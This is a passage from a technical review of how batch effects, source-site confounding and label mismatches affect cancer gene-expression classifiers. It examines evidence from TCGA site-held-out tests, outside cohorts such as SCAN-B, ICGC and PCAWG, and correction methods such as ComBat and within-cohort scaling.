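A direct test would give doctors or developers several classifiers, some of which fail at other hospitals, and measure whether explanations help them identify the ones that fail. *BC-SMART* (Tang, Weng and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a reader study of a tool that predicts from scans, biopsy images and clinical data whether chemotherapy before surgery will eliminate a breast cancer, and displays heatmaps and Shapley values. Both junior and senior medical teams performed better and felt more confident with the tool. But the study measured the effect of the whole tool, including its predictions, so it's unclear what the explanations added. The tool was also 83% accurate on patients from outside hospitals, so the study couldn't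 show whether the same explanations would have helped the teams notice a model that failed there, or only made them more confident in it.

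## Hospital and laboratory effects within one dataset

Researchers can check whether a classifier has learned patterns specific to particular laboratories, without relying on explanations of its predictions, by testing it on samples from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. This test is possible within TCGA because hundreds of hospitals contributed tumours to it, but very few groups have run one.

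### How a laboratory changes the readings

Batch effects are differences that arise in handling and measurement. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) list the technician, the batch of reagents and the time of day among the causes in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*. They also cite earlier work in which between 32% and 99.5% of the variables in each dataset were associated with the batch.

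In a simple model, each laboratory shifts and rescales each gene. Let $x_g$ be the level of gene $g$, on a log scale, that a reference laboratory would report. Laboratory $b$ then reports

$$y_{gb} = a_{gb} + s_{gb}\,x_g$$

where $a_{gb}$ is the shift and $s_{gb}$ the scale.

Suppose a classifier from the reference laboratory uses two genes. It subtracts the level of gene B from that of gene A, and calls the tumour lung cancer if the result is above zero and breast cancer otherwise. Here is what happens to one lung tumour in four laboratories:

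| Laboratory | Gene A | Gene B | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6 | 5 | 1 | Lung |
| Gene A shifted by −1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 | Breast |
| Gene A rescaled by 0.8 | 4.8 | 5 | −0.2 | Breast |
| Both genes shifted by −1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Lung |

On a log2 scale, a shift of −1.5 means that about 65% of the gene's RNA was lost, perhaps because the tissue sat too long before freezing. The loss changes the label if it affects only gene A, but not if it affects both genes equally.

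With many genes, much smaller shifts are enough. A linear classifier's score changes by the sum of each gene's weight times its shift. If 1,000 genes each have a weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.1, the score moves by 1 when all the shifts push it the same way, but typically by only about 0.03 when their directions are random.

### When the laboratory predicts the label

The same shift can raise a classifier's score. Suppose one laboratory had processed all the breast cancers in a dataset and another all the lung cancers. Gene A would read lower in the breast cancers even if its true level were the same in both, and a classifier could use that difference to tell the two cancers apart. Cross-validation would not expose the mistake, because the held-out samples come from the same two laboratories.

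Soneson and colleagues simulated this situation. They randomly divided real expression profiles from a clinical trial into two groups with no true difference, then added a batch effect. They selected genes and tuned four kinds of classifier correctly, using nested cross-validation. On new data, every classifier was wrong about half the time, as expected by chance.

When both groups were spread evenly over the two batches, cross-validation also gave an error of about 50%. The estimated error fell as the groups and batches corresponded more closely, and reached zero when each group was in a separate batch. *Model validation in machine learning* describes the warning sign of this fault as a high score when centres are mixed and a low score on a held-out centre. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging batches and then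 splitting them.

A blood test for breast cancer had this problem. In *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection*, Liefaard, Moore and colleagues (2023) measured RNA in the blood platelets of 266 women with breast cancer and 212 without it, from six hospitals. A support vector machine and an elastic net both had an AUC of 0.85 on held-out women. Their AUCs were only 0.55 and 0.54 on 73 new samples that one of the six hospitals collected later.

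Most of the women without cancer gave blood at one Amsterdam hospital, while most of the patients came from a cancer institute in the same city and a hospital in Boston. On average, the hospital explained 19% of the variation in gene expression and cancer explained 14%. The expression of genes involved in platelet activation differed strongly between hospitals, possibly because of delays in processing the blood. The cancer institute usually processed it within 2 to 6 hours, while the other Amsterdam hospital did so after 12 to 24 hours. When Liefaard and colleagues retrained the elastic net on the cancer institute's samples alone, it labelled 246 of 249 women from the other two hospitals as having cancer, although only 100 of them did.

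The retrained classifier had an AUC of 0.62 on later samples from its own hospital, so confounding between hospital and diagnosis was not the only problem. Either readings also change over time within a hospital, or platelets carry little information about breast cancer. Tumour tissue differs far more between cancer types than platelets do, so this study is a poor guide to how much accuracy a tumour classifier would lose.

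### Healthy tissue from GTEx, tumours from TCGA

Many researchers take healthy tissue from GTEx and tumours from TCGA, so the label largely matches the project. Wang, Armenia and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying cancer and normal RNA sequencing data from different sources*, processed 2,790 normal samples from GTEx, and 701 normal samples and 6,875 tumours from TCGA. In this collection, a rule that calls every GTEx sample normal and every TCGA sample a tumour has an accuracy of 93% and a balanced accuracy of 90% without using any expression data. It misclassifies all 701 normal TCGA samples, so papers that combine the projects should report accuracy on those samples separately.

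Even after the raw data from both projects had gone through the same software, the project a sample came from was the second-largest source of variation among bladder, prostate and thyroid samples, after tissue type.

The donors also differ in age. In *Comprehensive analysis of normal adjacent to tumor transcriptomes*, which covers eight tissues, the cancer patients were on average 12.2 years older than the GTEx donors. A network could therefore separate the groups partly by age, and better laboratory work would not prevent this.

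Jha, Quesnel-Vallières and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, call the two projects "perfectly confounded". To reduce this confounding, they added 12 smaller datasets, some of which contained tumour and normal tissue from the same donors. They also adjusted the average level of each gene across datasets. Their neural network separated tumour from normal tissue with 98.6% accuracy on held-out samples, and did almost as well on 172 lung samples from a separate dataset. However, they had also adjusted the lung samples, and the adjustment was specific to tissue and tumour, so it appears to require knowing which samples are tumours.

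This objection doesn't apply to their test on blood cells, because they left those samples unadjusted. The network, trained only on solid tumours, still distinguished leukaemias from healthy blood cells, though less accurately. A support vector machine and a random forest trained on the same data failed completely. This result favours the network, but the blood samples came from only three datasets, and differences between those datasets could have biased its answers in either direction.

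Some of what a classifier finds may be real even when project and label are linked. *Characterizing intergenic transcription at RNA polymerase II binding sites* compared TCGA tumours first with TCGA normal samples and then with GTEx ones. The markers from the two comparisons overlapped much more than expected by chance, except in oesophageal cancer.

Even within TCGA, the normal samples are spread unevenly across hospitals. In the data behind *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), ten source sites supplied 290 of the 727 normal samples. The paper therefore compared tumour and normal tissue within single sites, where a shift that affects the whole site cancels out. Expression of the gene PRAME, for example, was more than half a standard deviation higher in tumours at 20 of 30 sites and lower by that much at two. A difference found at so many sites is unlikely to come from one laboratory's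 methods.

### One cancer type per source site

TCGA gives each tumour a code for its tissue source site, the institution and study that contributed it. Chowdhury and Kamal found 672 codes among the 8,374 tumours they used to develop their classifiers. All tumours with the same code had the same type of cancer, so the code alone was enough to identify the type. A random split puts tumours from the same site into both the training and test data, so a classifier could score well partly by recognising sites.

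Neural networks can identify which site supplied a TCGA tumour from its microscope image. Those trained by Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, had average AUCs between 0.964 and 0.998 in six cancers. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, which suggests that staining and scanning mattered more than differences between patients. The researchers also predicted 58 features, such as mutations and tumour stage, both with sites shared between the training and test data and with sites kept separate. Keeping sites separate lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had been predictable no longer were.

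Whether the same happens with gene expression was unclear until Chowdhury and Kamal tested it. They first compared classifiers on random splits, using 1,000 genes chosen inside the training data. These are the balanced accuracies over 33 cancer types:

| Classifier | Cross-validation | Test set (2,095 tumours) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.933 | 0.936 |
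| Linear support vector machine | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.941 | 0.928 |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 0.893 |
| Stacking (all five combined) | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The perceptron had one hidden layer of 256 units. On the test set, the 95% confidence intervals for logistic regression (0.927 to 0.958) and the perceptron (0.919 to 0.952) largely overlap. Chowdhury and Kamal fixed every classifier's settings in advance, so a tuned or deeper network might have done better. With only 100 genes, the perceptron fell further behind in cross-validation, scoring 0.904 against 0.930 for logistic regression.

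Logistic regression was also the best calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.007 on the test set. Stacking was slightly more accurate in cross-validation, but Chowdhury and Kamal kept logistic regression because the gain of 0.0046 was below the 0.005 minimum they had set beforehand.

### Keeping sites apart

For the site test, they put all tumours with the same site code into the same fold and chose the genes again in each training set. The balanced accuracy of logistic regression fell from 0.947 to 0.920. They repeated the test with four other assignments of sites to folds, and the drop ranged from 0.010 to 0.027. They had decided in advance to call a drop of up to 0.01 small and one of up to 0.03 moderate.

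The loss was concentrated in very few cancers. Here is the recall of logistic regression for four of them under the original assignment:

| Cancer type | Random split | Sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Rectal | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 1.00 | 0 |
| Adrenocortical | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The leukaemia result is meaningless because one site supplied all the leukaemia samples, so holding out that site left the classifier with no examples to learn from. Excluding leukaemia, balanced accuracy over all samples fell by 0.026, and the colon and rectal losses account for about 0.019 of that. Every other type changed by less than 0.05. With colon cancer, rectal cancer and leukaemia all excluded, the drop was 0.003 to 0.008 across the five assignments.

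Nearly all the colon and rectal errors were confusions of one with the other. If a classifier guesses between two types at random, its two recalls add up to 1. They added up to 1.53 on the random split but only 0.91 with sites kept apart, so under this assignment the classifier could not tell colon from rectal cancer. TCGA's analysis had found the two indistinguishable at the molecular level, so much of the 0.68 recall for rectal cancer on the random split probably came from recognising sites.

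Some of the other assignments produced smaller losses. Recall for rectal cancer fell by at least 0.25 under all five, but the loss for colon cancer ranged from zero to 0.27. Part of the rectal loss may come from having fewer training examples, because holding out one code removed 44% of the rectal tumours. However, a single code also supplied 90% of the adrenocortical cancers, and recall for that type did not change.

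TCGA issues a separate site code for each combination of institution and study, so one hospital could have one code for its colon tumours and another for its rectal tumours. If the first code is in the training data and the second in the test data, a classifier that recognises the hospital will tend to misclassify its rectal tumours as colon cancer. The test would then overstate how much performance would drop at a completely new hospital.

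Boosted trees depended more on the site than logistic regression did. Their balanced accuracy fell by 0.029 over all cancer types and by 0.030 without the three problem cancers. Without those three, logistic regression lost only 0.008. Chowdhury and Kamal did not run the site test on their perceptron. The two methods they tested differed so much outside colorectal cancer that neither result can tell us how much a neural network's accuracy would fall.

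The test also can't show what caused the loss. Sites differ in how they store and process tissue, and also in their patients and the tumours they send. Either kind of difference could help a classifier recognise a site. TCGA also processed all the samples through one pipeline, so even a tumour from an unseen site resembles the training data more than one from an outside hospital would.

Still, the result is fairly reassuring about the high accuracies reported on TCGA. If they came mostly from recognising sites, logistic regression would have lost far more than 0.027. The rest of its accuracy must come from differences that hold across TCGA's sites, such as the activity of tissue genes.

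### Breast cancer subtypes in a Swedish cohort

Chowdhury and Kamal also tested a classifier outside TCGA, on 3,273 breast tumours from SCAN-B, a Swedish project that recruits patients from the general population. They had trained the classifier, a logistic regression, on 797 TCGA breast tumours to predict PAM50 subtype from 50 genes. Its balanced accuracy on SCAN-B was 0.855. A 50-gene panel chosen by the same selection method had scored 0.889 on 184 held-out TCGA tumours, with a confidence interval from 0.814 to 0.951, so there is no clear evidence that accuracy fell.

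One step in the preparation helps to explain the good result. In each cohort separately, they subtracted every gene's mean and divided by its standard deviation. If a laboratory shifts a gene by $a$ and rescales it by a positive $s$, this removes both effects:

$$\frac{y-\bar{y}}{\text{sd}(y)} = \frac{(a+sx)-(a+s\bar{x})}{s\,\text{sd}(x)} = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\text{sd}(x)}$$

Subtracting each cohort's mean works only if the two cohorts have a similar mix of tumours. If one had many more basal-like cancers, the subtraction would remove some of the real difference between the cohorts. A clinic also can't calculate a cohort mean from one patient, so it would need earlier samples measured in the same way.

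Boosted trees transferred less well, scoring 0.789. Chowdhury and Kamal suggest this is because trees compare each gene with a fixed cut-off, whereas a linear model adds up changes over many genes. Logistic regression using the 50 PAM50 genes scored 0.876, which is a natural upper limit because the SCAN-B labels were calculated from those genes.

Of the 60 highest-ranked genes, SCAN-B lacked five of the six long non-coding RNAs, which the cell does not translate into protein, but only three of the 51 protein-coding genes. Chowdhury and Kamal replaced the missing genes with the next ones on the list, so the test provides little evidence about the non-coding part of the panel.

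Accuracy also depended on the sequencing machine. It was 0.915 for the 304 tumours sequenced on a NextSeq and 0.849 for the 2,969 sequenced on a HiSeq 2000. All 11 models that Chowdhury and Kamal tried did better on the NextSeq tumours, although the two groups had nearly the same mix of subtypes, ages and tumour grades. The estimated gap was 0.065 (confidence interval 0.022 to 0.106). By comparison, filtering for sample quality when choosing genes changed accuracy by 0.007.

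A simple shift between the machines does not obviously explain the gap, because the HiSeq tumours made up over 90% of the cohort and so largely determined the means used for standardisation, which should have favoured them. Averaging over the whole cohort hid this gap, which was larger than the difference between most of the classifiers in the table above.

### Genes that follow sample quality

The quality filter comes from a companion study by the same two researchers, *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*. They measured a sample's quality by the number of genes expressed above 1 TPM, since fewer genes remain detectable in a poor sample. They correlated each gene's level with the logarithm of this number within cancer types, so that a gene would not be classed as quality-associated merely because one cancer had worse samples than another.

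About a third of the 3,000 candidate genes had a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 with the number of genes detected in a sample, the measure of sample quality. The share was 8% for protein-coding genes, 40% for long non-coding RNAs and highest, at 57%, for a mixed group of mostly pseudogenes, which are usually inactive copies of other genes. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since it means that quality accounts for 9% of a gene's variation within a cancer type. The number of detected genes also depends on how much of the sample is tumour and how active its cells are, so the researchers avoid calling these genes artefacts.

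Removing all the genes that followed quality before selection made almost no difference. With 1,000 genes, logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.943 on the test set with the filter and 0.942 without it, so the classifier evidently did not need these genes. The final selection also rejected most of them without the filter, when only about 5% of the 500 highest-ranked genes followed quality.

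The researchers had predicted that the filter would make the classifier more robust, narrowing the gap in accuracy between good and poor samples, but it did not. On SCAN-B, the filtered panel was not significantly better than the unfiltered one (0.855 against 0.848).

Poor quality caused few errors, so there was little room for improvement. In the later study, accuracy was 94.7% on tumours with a quality warning and 95.8% on the others. Logistic regression correctly classified 18 of the 19 tumours that the researchers had excluded as too poor to use. However, TCGA had found these samples good enough to accept, and a hospital's routine samples may be worse.

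The companion study also looked for batch effects directly. In the eight largest TCGA projects, the site and the plate (the tray on which the laboratory processed a group of samples) explained two to three times as much of the main variation as expected by chance. The researchers did not correct for this, because site and cancer type coincide so closely that a correction would also have removed real differences between cancers.

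### Deep expression models at unseen sites

*In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (Wang, Purucker and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a site test of a deep expression model. The model, PRTS, has 220 million parameters and, like GeneICL, needs no training for each task. Its TCGA tasks were to predict survival and other clinical or DNA-derived features, not cancer type.

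A comparison on 34 tasks used random folds and folds that kept each site's samples together. The score was rank correlation, which for two classes equals twice the AUC minus 1. PRTS's average score was 0.023 lower at unseen sites (confidence interval 0.008 to 0.043), which is a fall of about 0.01 in AUC for a two-class task. The score of the tabular model TabPFN v3.5 fell by 0.012.

They also built a predictor that used only each patient's source site. Its median rank correlation was 0.111, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.56, whereas PRTS averaged 0.385 over all 44 TCGA tasks. The site therefore carries some information about patients' outcomes, but the deep model's scores depended little on it.

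Small site effects can still affect which model looks best. With random folds, PRTS led TabPFN by 0.018, a statistically clear margin. At unseen sites, the lead shrank to 0.007, which could be due to chance, though PRTS stayed ahead of the linear and tree-based methods.

The corresponding test is missing for neural networks that classify cancer type. Chowdhury and Kamal list seven earlier expression classifiers, including that of Mostavi and colleagues, and none reported a result with training and test samples from different sites. TCGA already records the site codes, so a group that has trained such a network could run the test by repeating its cross-validation with folds split by site.

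## Tests on research cohorts from other sources

Unlike an unseen site within TCGA, a cohort from another project can differ in sequencing, software, the genes reported and even how labels are defined. Chowdhury and Kamal's breast subtype classifier still performed well on one such cohort, SCAN-B. The scores of two deep networks that classify cancer type each fell by between five and six percentage points.

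### From TCGA to ICGC

Divate, Tyagi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Pan-Cancer Classification Model*, trained a network with five hidden layers on tumours from the TCGA data portal, which also hosts data on some childhood and blood cancers from other projects. They merged a few closely related cancers, leaving 37 types. The merged cancers included colon and rectal cancer, the pair that is hardest to tell apart in TCGA. The network correctly labelled 2,772 of 2,848 held-out tumours (97.3%).

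They then used Shapley values to pick out 976 genes and trained a second network on those genes alone, which also scored 97%. This second score is slightly suspect, because they had used tumours from the whole collection to choose the genes. The test on ICGC, which apparently used the smaller network, does not have this problem.

ICGC's download service also supplies TCGA's tumour data, under project codes ending in "-US", so the two collections overlap. The mutation study *HiFIseek* obtained its TCGA data this way. Divate and colleagues removed the shared samples. The network correctly labelled 1,905 (91.4%) of the remaining 2,085 tumours, which covered 18 cancer types.

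More than half of the errors were in pancreatic cancer. The network mislabelled 102 of about 390 pancreatic tumours but only 78 tumours of other types, for which its accuracy was 95.4%. On TCGA, the original network had recognised more than 95% of pancreatic tumours.

Of the 102 errors, 74 came from a single Canadian project, and all 74 tumours lacked readings for some of the 976 genes, usually 35. Divate and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, the same input the network would get if those genes were not expressed. This may well have caused the errors, but the Canadian samples could also have differed in other ways, such as how much normal pancreas they contained. Setting the same genes to zero in TCGA's pancreatic tumours would show how much of the fall in accuracy is due to the missing readings.

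Among the other cancers, the network made no errors on eight types, including lung adenocarcinoma and prostate cancer, but recognised only 80% of colorectal and 33% of cervical cancers. It correctly classified 88.1% of the 395 metastases and 92.1% of the other tumours.

### A test cohort that overlaps with TCGA

The convolutional network in *A novel statistical feature selection framework for biomarker discovery and cancer classification* scored 99.3% on TCGA tumours of ten types and 94% on 669 tumours from the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes (PCAWG). Balanced accuracy fell from 98.8% to 92.0%, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.002 to 0.012, which is still low.

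PCAWG lacked 300 of the network's 1,205 input genes, and the researchers set these to zero. They attribute most of the fall in performance to the missing genes, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing the same genes from TCGA samples. How much a zero distorts the input depends on the scale. For a gene with an average log level of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a zero is five standard deviations below average on the log scale but exactly average after standardisation.

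PCAWG is also not independent of TCGA, which is a bigger problem. *Genomic basis for RNA alterations in cancer*, the project's paper on its RNA data, reports that PCAWG analysed samples from both ICGC and TCGA. *Global impact of somatic structural variation on the DNA methylome* counts 790 TCGA cases among the 1,232 PCAWG cases with RNA data, or 64%. The researchers who built the ten-type network call PCAWG an independent cohort and do not mention removing the patients it shares with TCGA.

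*HYENA detects oncogenes activated by distal enhancers in cancer* lists PCAWG tumours by type, which allows a rough estimate of the overlap. About 350 of the listed tumours belong to the network's ten types and have TCGA codes. If they all came from TCGA, about half of the 669 test tumours were already in the network's dataset, and the network had trained on roughly four in five of those.

The list also casts doubt on the labels. The test set supposedly contained 185 papillary kidney cancers, but *HYENA detects oncogenes activated by distal enhancers in cancer* lists only 31, out of 160 kidney cancers of all kinds. The test set also had 90 lung adenocarcinomas, while the paper lists 37, or 84 lung cancers if squamous cancers are included. The researchers therefore probably gave all tumours from the same organ one label. This would make the task easy for kidney cancers, because the network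 had only one kidney class to choose, but harder for lung cancers, because it would have to classify squamous cancers as adenocarcinomas. The network's recall was 98% for kidney and 80% for lung.

The overlap probably raised the 94%, while the missing genes and mixed labels may have lowered it, so the figure is a poor guide to accuracy on new patients. The researchers tested simpler classifiers only on TCGA, where logistic regression with 350 genes scored 99.2%, so the 94% also can't show whether a network transfers better than a simpler model.

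### Scores that carried over

Some classifiers have kept nearly all their accuracy on outside data. Jha and colleagues' network for distinguishing tumour from normal samples did almost as well on a separate lung dataset as on held-out samples from the 13 datasets that supplied its training data. A support vector machine and a random forest performed similarly on the lung samples. However, all three had the benefit of the adjustment that seems to require knowing which samples are tumours.

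Crawford, Chikina and Greene (2024), in *Best holdout assessment is sufficient for cancer transcriptomic model selection*, provide broader evidence, though on a different task. They used gene expression to predict whether a cancer had a mutation in each of about 70 cancer genes. They trained LASSO models on TCGA tumours and tested them on 1,402 cell lines from the Cancer Cell Line Encyclopedia, then did the reverse. They measured performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a model's precision over successive cutoffs in its ranking of the samples, minus the score that guessing would give.

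For most genes, models trained on tumours did about as well on cell lines as on held-out tumours. IDH1 was one exception, perhaps because few glioma cell lines have the IDH mutations that occur in patients' gliomas. Most models trained on cell lines did worse on tumours than on held-out cell lines. One likely reason is that there were far fewer cell lines to train on.

Part of this success may come from the total number of mutations in each sample, which the models received along with gene expression. A heavily mutated sample, whether a tumour or a cell line, is more likely to have a mutation in any particular gene.

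Researchers often prefer short gene lists in the belief that they transfer better. To test this, Crawford and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a model. One was to take the model with the best score on held-out samples from the training source. The other was to take the smallest model whose score was within one standard error of the best. The best LASSO models typically used about 100 genes and the smallest good ones about ten. This is how often each did better on the new data:

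| Test | Best model | Smallest good model | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO, tumours to cell lines (71 genes) | 37 | 24 | 10 |
| LASSO, cell lines to tumours (66 genes) | 30 | 25 | 11 |
| LASSO, to a cancer type left out of training (291 combinations) | 135 | 130 | 26 |
| Neural network, tumours to cell lines (71 genes) | 28 | 21 | 22 |

None of the LASSO differences was significant. A small network was one with few hidden units. Performance on both tumours and cell lines rose until the first hidden layer had between 10 and 50 units, then levelled off. Researchers who want a model to work on data from other sources therefore have no general reason to give up accuracy on held-out samples to get a smaller model, although a short gene list may still be cheaper to measure.

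### Rankings and cut-offs

These results seem to conflict with those of Hanczar and colleagues, whose networks trained on patients classified only 59% of cell lines correctly. However, the two studies used different tasks and different performance measures. Crawford and colleagues' measure depends only on how a model ranks the samples, whereas accuracy also depends on the cut-off.

Suppose a classifier's scores average 3 for tumours and 0 for normal tissue, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the cut-off is 1.5. It labels 93% of each group correctly and has an AUC of 0.98. If a new laboratory's readings raise every score by 3, the samples keep the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But the classifier now labels almost every sample as a tumour, so it gets only 7% of the normal samples right.

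Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, found exactly this pattern in nine microarray cohorts covering pancreatic, breast and lung cancer. For each cancer, Angelakis trained logistic regressions on one cohort to separate tumours from non-tumour tissue, then applied them to two other cohorts with the same scaling and cut-off and no batch correction. These are some of the results:

| Cancer and outside cohort | Genes | AUC | Tumours recognised | Non-tumour samples recognised |
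|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, GSE109169 | 5,796 | 0.989 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Pancreas, GSE28735 | 19 | 0.897 | 3 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Lung, GSE18842 | 19 | 0.999 | 44 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Lung, GSE7670 | 19 | 0.996 | 26 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

The same lung classifier had an AUC above 0.99 in both cohorts, but with its existing cut-off it was nearly perfect in one and useless in the other. The AUC alone would not have revealed this failure. The models were linear, so the failure cannot be attributed to neural networks. A laboratory could fix such a classifier by resetting the cut-off, but it would first need some labelled samples of its own.

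A classifier that names the cancer type has no cut-off of this kind, because it picks the class with the highest score. A shift causes an error only if it lifts the score of a wrong class above that of the correct one. This may help explain why eight cancer types were classified without error in the ICGC data.

The genes transferred less reliably than the rankings. Of the genes whose expression differed significantly between tumour and non-tumour tissue in Angelakis's training cohorts, 16% to 40% were confirmed in both of the other cohorts for that cancer. Among genes with at least a twofold difference, 50% to 84% were confirmed.

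### Cohorts that use different labels

Accuracy can also fall because two cohorts define their classes differently. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on METABRIC, a breast cancer cohort labelled with the five PAM50 subtypes and a sixth, "claudin-low". They tested the model on two cohorts that use only the PAM50 labels, so every tumour it called claudin-low counted as an error.

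The model's accuracy was 73.8% on both held-out METABRIC tumours and 987 TCGA tumours, and 63.2% on 266 tumours from the GSE21653 cohort. In TCGA, it labelled 75 tumours claudin-low, including 22% of the basal-like tumours and 44% of the normal-like ones. When Liu and colleagues excluded that label and used the model's next choice, 59 of the 75 became correct, and accuracy rose to 79.7%. The same change raised accuracy on GSE21653 to 68.4%, so about half of the apparent 10.6-point fall on that cohort came from the claudin-low label.

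Choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among six, so the corrected scores are not directly comparable with the METABRIC score, and the 79.7% does not mean that the model works better on TCGA than on METABRIC. Average scores are even more sensitive to the choice of classes. The same uncorrected TCGA predictions had a macro-F1 of 0.585 with claudin-low in the average and 0.702 without it.

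The problem affects other classifiers too. On a subset of 694 TCGA patients, barring the label raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points for logistic regression, 5.9 for XGBoost and 3.5 for a random forest. Liu and colleagues also tested a transformer, a kind of deep network. Before any correction, it scored 66.1% on TCGA, compared with 73.8% for logistic regression. It trailed by a similar margin on METABRIC, so the change of cohort does not explain most of the gap.

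### Whether subtler labels transfer worse

A tumour's organ of origin strongly affects the activity of many genes. Other labels, such as whether a patient will respond to a drug, rest on much weaker signals. Classifiers for these labels probably transfer less well to other cohorts, because a shift between cohorts that is too small to confuse liver with prostate may be larger than the difference between responders and non-responders.

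Liang, Chhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability*, tested nine published models that predict the response to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. All the test cohorts were new to the models. The five models that use bulk RNA mostly performed close to chance. AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.52 for a model built for one type of breast cancer, and from 0.32 to 0.75 for a neural network called IRNet. A fixed set of immune genes reached 0.89 in one cohort but 0.52 in another.

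One model, NetBio, had perfect scores on a single cohort, but Liang and colleagues suspect overfitting. NetBio retrains on each new cohort and uses leave-one-out cross-validation, so this was not a test of a fixed model. The four single-cell models generally did better, but their results also varied widely between cohorts.

Deng and Zhang, in *Associations of Normalization and Regularization with Machine Learning Overfitting in Cross-dataset Classification*, predicted whether cancer patients had died by the end of follow-up. Among models for lung adenocarcinoma trained on TCGA, the best balanced accuracy was 81% on held-out TCGA patients and 65% on patients from Singapore. Among models trained on the Singapore patients, it was 94% on held-out Singapore patients and 56% on TCGA patients.

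These drops in performance look much larger than the one from TCGA to ICGC, but the studies do not show how much of the difference is due to subtler labels. Deng and Zhang reported the best of many combinations of settings, which inflates scores most on small internal test sets. Their label also depends on how long each project followed its patients, so "alive" can mean different things in the two cohorts. Response to immunotherapy depends on the drug, and IRNet did better for patients on one class of checkpoint inhibitor than for those on another. Bohl and colleagues found in their benchmark of clinical tasks that such predictions can also be poor when the cohort stays the same.

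There are also exceptions in both directions. Crawford and colleagues' models ranked cell lines about as well as tumours, even though mutations can have subtle effects on gene expression. Angelakis's cut-offs failed on one of the easiest tasks, telling tumour from normal tissue. The accuracy of a cancer-type network on ICGC is therefore weak evidence of how well a network for prognosis or treatment response would transfer, and a developer would need to test each task separately.

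### Corrections that need a batch of new samples

Several methods can reduce the differences between cohorts before or after classification. Many of them estimate those differences from a group of new samples, which a clinic testing one patient does not have.

ComBat, a widely used batch correction method, estimates a shift and a scale for each gene in each batch. With few samples, a gene's observed shift is unreliable, so ComBat pulls it towards the average shift of all genes in the batch. After putting the genes on a common scale, it estimates the shift as

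$$\gamma^* = \frac{n\tau^2\,\hat\gamma + \sigma^2\,\bar\gamma}{n\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the gene's observed shift over $n$ samples, $\bar\gamma$ is the average shift over all genes, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true shifts between genes, and $\sigma^2$ is the gene's variance between samples in the batch. Suppose $\hat\gamma$ is 2, $\bar\gamma$ is 0.5, $\tau^2$ is 0.25 and $\sigma^2$ is 1. With 100 samples, ComBat estimates a shift of 1.94 and subtracts nearly all of the observed difference. With four samples, it estimates 1.25.

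ComBat does not work on a single sample. The estimated shift is then just the difference between this patient's reading and the usual one, which includes whatever is distinctive about the tumour, and there is no way to estimate the scale. ComBat can also use known labels to avoid treating differences between cancer types as batch effects, but a new patient's label is what the classifier is supposed to predict.

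Jha and colleagues considered ComBat for their 14 datasets, but it needed at least two sources for each type of tissue or tumour. Only 11 of their 19 normal tissues and 7 of their 18 tumour types had enough suitable data, and correcting even those meant losing about 5,500 genes. On that subset, the network's attributions after ComBat correlated strongly (0.90) with those after their own simpler adjustment. This suggests that the choice of correction hardly affected which genes looked important, but the comparison did not test accuracy on a new cohort.

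Scaling within each cohort is simpler. Chowdhury and Kamal standardised each gene separately in TCGA and SCAN-B. Liu and colleagues instead ranked the tumours in each cohort by their level of a gene and converted the ranks to a standard bell curve:

$$x' = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\text{rank}}{n+1}\right)$$

In a cohort of 99 tumours, the tumour with the highest reading gets a score of 2.33 and the middle one gets zero, whatever the units. This scoring allowed a model trained on METABRIC's microarray data to work on TCGA's RNA-seq data.

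As on SCAN-B, both methods depend on the cohorts having a similar mix of tumours. Suppose a gene's level is 10 in basal-like tumours and 4 in all others, and 20% of the training tumours are basal-like. The training mean is 5.2, so subtracting it puts basal-like tumours at 4.8 and the others at −1.2, with a natural cut-off of 1.8 halfway between them. If 80% of the tumours in a new cohort are basal-like, its mean is 8.8. Even with perfect measurements, basal-like tumours are then at 1.2, below the cut-off, and the classifier mislabels all of them.

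Scaling also does not guarantee a good result when the signal is weak. Deng and Zhang tried several further normalisation methods on data that had already been standardised. Within a dataset, gene selection and normalisation raised balanced accuracy by a median of 0.035 to 0.214, depending on the cancer and the method. Between datasets, the change ranged from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.079. The within-dataset gains are probably too high, because the researchers took the best result over many gene-selection thresholds. LASSO without the further normalisation did better between datasets than most of the other models.

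Another correction adjusts the predicted probabilities for the mix of classes and leaves the gene levels unchanged. If a class has frequency $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the training data and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ in the new cohort, the correction multiplies its probability by $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives a breast tumour a 60% probability of being luminal B and 40% of being luminal A. If luminal B is half as common in the new cohort as in the training data, and luminal A is one and a half times as common, the probabilities become 33% and 67%, so the predicted label changes to luminal A.

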